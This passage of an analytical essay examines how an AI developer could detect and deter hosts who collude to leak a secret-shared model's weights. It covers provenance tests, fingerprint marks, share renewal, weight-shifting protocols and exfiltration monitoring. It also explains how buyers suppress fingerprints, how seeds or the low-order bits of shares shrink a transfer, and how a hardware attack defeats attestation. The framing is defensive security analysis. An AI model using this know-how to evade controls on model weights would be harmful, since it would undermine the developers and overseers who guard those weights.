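A reward works only if someone reports the leak, but a developer can also look for leaks itself. It can mark the model to help identify copies, change the shares so that old ones stop working, or watch for shares leaving a host's data centre. Researchers have tested marks and changing weights on real language models, though not on models split into secret shares. There is much less public evidence on monitored transfers.

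### Recognising a copy from its weights

If nobody has altered a leaked copy, the developer can compare the files. But a buyer may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data), which changes its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test for such cases. The test assumes that the two models began training from separate random numbers. Under that assumption, one can construct many alternative versions of one model that were just as likely to arise, and measure how closely each resembles the other model. If the assumption is true, the chance that the real version resembles the other model more closely than all of 999 alternatives is 1 in 1,000.

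The test picked out every related pair among the 210 pairs formed from 21 published models. It still worked when one of the models had been heavily fine-tuned. A looser version, which gives no exact probabilities, could still recognise a related model after individual layers had been retrained from scratch. A buyer would therefore find it hard to disguise the weights from a developer who could examine the buyer's copy, but getting that copy is difficult.

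### Recognising a copy from its answers

When the buyer offers the model only through an interface, the developer can still test it by sending prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspect and the original the same random prompts, chosen to have no obvious continuation, and count how often both produce the same first token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the tester then compares the suspect with several control models in the same way, and reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than with any control.

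Suppose the suspect agrees with the original on 550 of 1,000 prompts and with each of ten controls on 400. The gap of 15 percentage points is 6.7 times its standard error, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion trials. With 100 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the gap is 2.1 standard errors and would arise by chance about 1.7 percent of the time. Making ten comparisons raises the odds that at least one gap looks significant by chance, so the probability for the strongest comparison must be 0.5 percent or lower. The tester would therefore report no match with 100 prompts.

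Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches they reported were correct.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer method that compares models' mistakes. It searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 on which the original confidently chooses the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom chooses that answer. In one example, a fine-tuned relative of the original matched its answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched 10. On 40 questions picked at random, the relative matched 32 and the unrelated model 21.

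Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. At a setting that wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models as related, their method, Stemma, recognised 87.8 percent of related models, while the test by Nikolić and colleagues recognised 19.4 percent. Much of this gap comes from the format of the prompts. When every model received plain text instead of chat messages, Stemma recognised 89.8 percent and the best older method 81.6 percent.

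A 1 percent error rate is still high for a developer that has to search widely. If it screened 1,000 public services and one of them ran the leaked model, it could expect about ten false alarms, and each flagged service would have only about an 8 percent chance of running the leaked model. Zhang and colleagues advise against taking legal or other action on a score alone. Their benchmark also counts some distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, as relatives, so a match does not rule out imitation. Both tests assume that the provider does not try to evade them.

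### Adding marks to the model

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give particular answers to secret prompts. These prompt-answer pairs are called fingerprints, and using more of them can reduce false accusations. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without significantly harming its performance. An earlier design, which paired ordinary English prompts with random answers, began to damage the model after 256 fingerprints.

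The improvement comes from choosing answers that are plausible but uncommon. For each prompt, the developer ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the top tokens that together account for 80 percent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The model needs little retraining to give such an answer. An outsider who knows the method can't tell which of the three tokens the developer picked, so an unmarked model should match at most a third of the time.

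If the developer checks M marks and claims the model when more than m respond, the chance of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²).

With a threshold of half, the formula gives about 1 in 260 for 100 marks and about 1 in 67,000 for 200 marks. The developer also needs spare marks because each check shows the secret prompt to whoever runs the model, who can then block that prompt.

Many of these marks survive ordinary changes to the model. When the developer inserted 8,192 marks, more than 60 percent still worked after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. A buyer might also merge the model with another by combining their weights. *KinGuard* (2026), which embeds its mark as a body of knowledge, recognised the model nearly every time under four merging methods that quickly erased two older kinds of mark. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports complete success under four merging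 methods in three model families, even when the marked model supplied only 40 percent of the mixture. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) also withstands merging, but it fades as the owner keeps fine-tuning the model.

Marks fail much more often when someone is trying to hide them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten published schemes against a host that has the marked weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts and must keep the model useful to its customers. Eight schemes failed on every check, including the one described above that uses plausible but uncommon answers. The other two failed on 94 and 65 percent of checks. Many schemes shared the same weaknesses, such as making the model unusually confident in its marked answers.

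*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that testing marks against ordinary changes to a model can be misleading. Further fine-tuning removed none of the three marks the paper examined, but deliberate suppression hid them 90 to 100 percent of the time without changing the weights.

The scheme with the 65 percent failure rate leaves a statistical pattern in the model's wording instead of a fixed answer. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) also uses a statistical pattern, and its pattern survived all of the paper's own tests, including one in which an adversary paraphrased the answers. Patterns may be the most promising kind of mark, but designers tend to think of fewer attacks on their own scheme than outsiders do. A buyer who has paid $3 billion for a model can afford to hire specialists to look for marks,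 so marks will probably expose mainly careless buyers.

### Marks that identify the hosts

As with Miqu's watermark, a mark common to all hosts can't show which of them leaked the model. The same problem arises in federated learning, where many clients train a model together and each receives a full copy. *EmbTracker* (2026) points out that a mark common to all clients proves only that the model belongs to the group.

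Federated systems can solve this by giving every client a differently marked copy. In *ZK-Trace* (2026), which concerns models that detect interference with satellite navigation, the tracer identified the right client in all 100 trials per data set with ten clients and all 400 with forty. It also traced every tested pair of colluding clients, but did less well with larger groups. Colluders can compare or average their copies to find and weaken the marks, and *BlackCATT* (2026) found that marking each copy separately is not enough to withstand this.

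Hosts of a secret-shared model have no copies of their own to mark. The developer would instead have to arrange for each possible quorum, meaning each group just large enough to rebuild the model, to recover a different version. With three of five hosts, there are ten quorums. The developer could make ten marked versions and split each among the three hosts of one quorum, so that all three shares are necessary. Each host belongs to six quorums and would have to store six shares. The storage grows rapidly with the size of the panel:

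| Panel | Marked versions | Shares per host | Storage per host, trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | 10 | 6 | 48 terabytes |
| Any 4 of 7 | 35 | 20 | 160 terabytes |
| Any 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 92,378 | 739,000 terabytes |

Splitting one common model and adding a small marked patch for each quorum would save most of this space, but colluders could then rebuild the common model without the patch.

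With five hosts, three colluders can recover only one version and have nothing to compare it with, but four can recover four versions. To make comparison less useful, the developer could put each mark in a random selection of versions, as Nasery, Hayase and colleagues propose for copies sent to different companies. In their simulations with 2,048 copies, the developer almost always identified at least one of three colluding copies once it used more than 2,048 marks, with about a quarter of them in each copy. That would be enough here, because identifying one version would reveal three guilty hosts, although the fourth would remain unidentified. The result assumes that the colluders pass on any answer that all their versions give. The attacks on single marks show that they may find a way to suppress it.

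As with traceable shares, the developer could frame innocent hosts, in this case by publishing one of the ten versions itself. To prevent this, an independent party would have to create the marks and split the versions without letting the developer keep them.

Suppose quorum marks raised the chance of attribution in the five-host example from 0.1 to 0.5. The penalty probability would become

p = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent,

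and the break-even penalty would fall from $200 billion to $40 billion. That is less than half of Microsoft's cash and short-term investments, though still more than twice the value of Fireworks.

This improvement depends on the developer noticing the copy. Every test of a model's origin needs either its weights or its answers, and a buyer that runs the model on private machines for its own staff gives the developer neither. If hosts sold only to such buyers and the chance of noticing fell to 0.02, the penalty would have to be $400 billion even with the better marks.

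### Renewing the shares

A thief might steal one share of a secret this year and another the next. To guard against this, *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed renewing the shares from time to time without changing the secret, so that shares from different periods can't be combined to recover it.

*Secure Anonymous Broadcast* (2014) writes the renewal step as

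φ*(x) = φ(x) + δ(x), with δ(0) = 0.

Here φ is the curve that hides the secret, and δ is a random curve that passes through zero. Adding δ moves every share but leaves the secret where it was. In the earlier example, the line 42 + 15x hid the weight 42, modulo 101. If the hosts add the line 20x, their shares change as follows:

| Host | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 20 | 77 |
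| 2 | 72 | 40 | 11 |
| 3 | 87 | 60 | 46 |

Hosts 1 and 2 can still recover the weight from their new shares, since 2 × 77 − 11 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101. A thief with host 1's old share and host 2's new one gets 2 × 57 − 11 = 103, which is 2 modulo 101 instead of 42.

In the version that *Pivot* (2026) describes, every host contributes a random curve and the hosts add the curves together, so the total is unpredictable as long as one host chooses its curve honestly. If hosts renewed the shares of a trillion-weight model this way and sent every number in full, each would have to send 8 terabytes to each of the other four. Sending all of it at 1 gigabit a second would take about three days. With additive shares, two hosts can avoid most of this traffic by expanding the same short random seed into a long list of numbers, which one adds to its share and the other subtracts.

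Renewing the shares protects against thieves much better than against the hosts. The honest hosts in *Pivot* erase their old shares after each renewal, but a host that plans to sell can keep them. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), which applies renewal to signing keys, states that an adversary who controls a threshold of parties within one period learns the secret. Three colluding hosts can always combine their shares from the same period.

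Renewing the shares can still help the developer make its case, because it makes a break-in a less believable excuse. Suppose each of the five hosts has a 20 percent chance of losing its share to the same group of thieves within two years. If the shares never change, the thieves have a 5.8 percent chance of getting at least three. If the hosts renew their shares every month, the thieves must steal from at least three hosts in the same month. The chance of that is about 0.014 percent, roughly 400 times smaller, provided the break-ins are independent and each exposes only the current share. A flaw in software that all five hosts use would make simultaneous thefts far more likely, so the developer would have to rule that out.

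Renewal therefore mainly raises the chance of proof. It does not help the developer notice the leak or tell which three hosts were responsible. If renewal raised the chance of proof from 0.5 to 0.8, p would rise to 0.8 percent and the break-even penalty would fall to $125 billion.

### Changing the weights while the model runs

Unextractable Protocol Models, a design from Long and colleagues, apply a similar idea to the weights themselves. Each participant runs its own readable block of layers and passes the results to the next participant. The participants are strangers who join and leave over the internet, so one of them could collect the whole model by rejoining repeatedly and receiving a different block each time.

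To prevent this, neighbouring participants keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. At each step:

1. One participant generates a random matrix T and its inverse, and sends the pair to its neighbour.
2. The first participant multiplies its outgoing weights by T.
3. The neighbour multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse of T.
4. Both discard T.

An example with single numbers shows why old and new blocks don't match. Suppose one block multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 7, for a combined factor of 42. If T is 2, the first block is multiplied by 2 and the second divided by 2, which gives 12 and 3.5, and their product is still 42. A later step with T equal to 5 turns them into 60 and 0.7. Someone who combines the earlier 12 with the later 0.7 gets 8.4 instead of 42.

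Long and colleagues measured the overhead of changing the shares on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Changing them every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to the response time, 0.1 percent to network traffic and 10 percent to the memory used on each accelerator. The model predicted text as well after 10,000 changes as before, but at that pace 10,000 changes take only three and a half days, and two years of service would require about 2.1 million. Rounding errors build up with each change, and models running at low precision became unusable unless the participants kept a high-precision copy on disk and made the changes there. All the tests ran on one machine, so real networks may add delays.

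Long and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair a model assembled from mismatched blocks. At first the model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Making it useful took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch. For a frontier model, the thief would still have to pay most of the original training cost. But the experiment used a small model and one kind of repair, and a better method might need much less training. Long and colleagues also describe a shortcut for an attacker who can pass the same input through the network at two different times, though they consider this impractical and easy to prevent.

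The protection depends on the attacker controlling only a small part of the network. Suppose three randomly assigned participants run each of ten blocks, and the shares change every 30 seconds for about a year. To assemble the model, the attacker has to reach all ten blocks within three consecutive steps. By Long and colleagues' formula, an attacker with 1 percent of the machines succeeds about once in 43,000 tries, and one with 5 percent is almost certain to succeed.

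A fixed panel of five hosts would protect the weights much less well than this crowd of strangers. Together the hosts always hold every block, so copies they all take at the same time fit together. They can also combine copies taken at different times, because both neighbours see each matrix T before discarding it, and a host that secretly keeps them all can convert its block from one moment to another. Each block is readable, so a single host can also sell its part of the model, which a host with a secret share can't do. Rebuilding the full model does require every block, so two or three dishonest hosts can't do it unless they hold all the blocks between them. For a permanent panel, the constant changes would add little to any of the four factors of p.

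### Watching for 8 terabytes

Marks and changing shares can't reveal a sale to a buyer who keeps the model private. The seller still has to transfer the data, so a developer that could observe the transfer might notice even this kind of leak. A host's 8-terabyte share of a trillion-parameter model looks random, so ordinary compression can't make the transfer smaller.

Colluders may not need to transfer their full shares, however. In additive schemes, the hosts usually work with 64-bit numbers to leave room for calculations, while the weight may fit into 16 bits. The last 16 bits of each share are then enough to recover the weight, which reduces the transfer to 2 terabytes. Similarly, if every weight in the decimal example from the beginning were a single digit, the shares 17, 88 and 99 would hide the weight 4, and the colluders could find it from the last digits alone, since 7 + 8 + 9 = 24,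 which ends in 4.

| Outbound speed | Full share, 8 terabytes | Last 16 bits, 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 74 days | 19 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 7.4 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 18 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes |

A developer that set its limits by the full share would therefore allow colluders four times the speed it intended.

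Seeds are a more serious problem. In additive sharing, all but one of the shares are lists of random numbers, so the developer can replace each of these with a short seed from which a program generates the list. *DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes this technique as a way to reduce communication. One party receives a full-length share, and every other party receives only a seed, which can generate shares of any number of values.

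In an additive scheme with five hosts, four would hold seeds of perhaps 32 bytes, short enough to read out over the phone. They could give their seeds to the host with the full share, which could then rebuild the model without a large transfer between data centres. In Shamir's scheme, seeds can replace fewer shares. With a threshold of three, the developer can generate two of the five shares from seeds but must calculate the other three.

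The developer can avoid this by giving every host a full-length share made from fresh random numbers and keeping no seed. This would use more storage and network traffic, but it would make each share slow to move. Even then, once the colluders have rebuilt the model at one host, the buyer could use it there through an ordinary interface without moving the finished copy out of the building.

### Controls in a building the host owns

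AI developers already use the size of their models as a defence. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It reasoned that a slow enough connection would give its staff time to notice a theft before the thief had the whole file. OpenAI argued in 2024 for accelerators that can prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip. Both developers are trying to protect their weights from intruders or dishonest staff. But a dishonest host controls the equipment that is supposed to enforce the transfer limit.

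Hosts that run a model under multiparty computation also have to exchange large amounts of data that look random, so a monitor can't tell by inspection whether a packet belongs to the computation or to a stolen share. It can count bytes, because the protocol determines how much data each query should produce. The count would have to be accurate, because a host could send 8 terabytes over 90 days by adding only about 8 megabits a second to its traffic.

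A tamper-evident log would keep the host from secretly rewriting its records. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and the host regularly sends the latest hash to the developer. If the host later changes or deletes an entry, the log no longer matches the hash the developer holds. But this protects only existing entries. If the host copies its share with a program that writes no entry, the hashes still match.

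Hardware attestation addresses part of this weakness. A processor uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which software it is running. The developer releases the share only to machines running approved software, which could record every access in the log and block any export of the share.

But a host has physical access to the machine and can use it to attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers including a group at Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from current Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can make an unapproved machine look like an approved one. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against people who can open the server.

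Eight terabytes fit on a single hard drive, so if a host can read its share outside the approved software, an employee can also carry it out in a bag. The developer could make this harder by placing the machines in someone else's data centre, with its own guards and network monitor, but the data centre's owner would then be another party that colluders might bribe.

There are no known public figures for how often such controls catch a host that is trying to defeat them. Their possible effect on the penalty is large, because a monitor that catches a transfer also knows which host made it. Suppose monitoring catches a quarter of transfers and attributes each one correctly, while the chances of proof and collection stay at 0.5. The other three quarters of leaks face the old p of 0.5 percent. For a host that sends out its share,

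p = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.005 = 6.6 percent.

The break-even penalty falls to about $15 billion, less than Fireworks' value of $17.5 billion. To reach the 5.7 percent that such a host requires, monitoring would have to catch about 21 percent of transfers. A host that only receives the others' shares would escape this check unless it also had to send something. The catch rate must also hold for the method the colluders would choose. If the monitor catches half of all network transfers but never finds a hard drive in a bag, hosts will use hard drives, and p will stay at 0.5 percent.

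A developer could measure this chance directly, which it can't do for most of the other factors. With the consent of a host's management, it could ask an employee to try to smuggle out a dummy share and see whether anyone notices. If the host caught 10 of 20 such attempts, the true detection rate would probably lie between 27 and 73 percent, which is above the 21 percent mark. The trials would show how well the controls work against an employee acting alone, but not against managers who had approved the sale. Those managers could switch off monitors that the employee had to avoid, and the developer could hardly expect them to simulate this honestly in a test.
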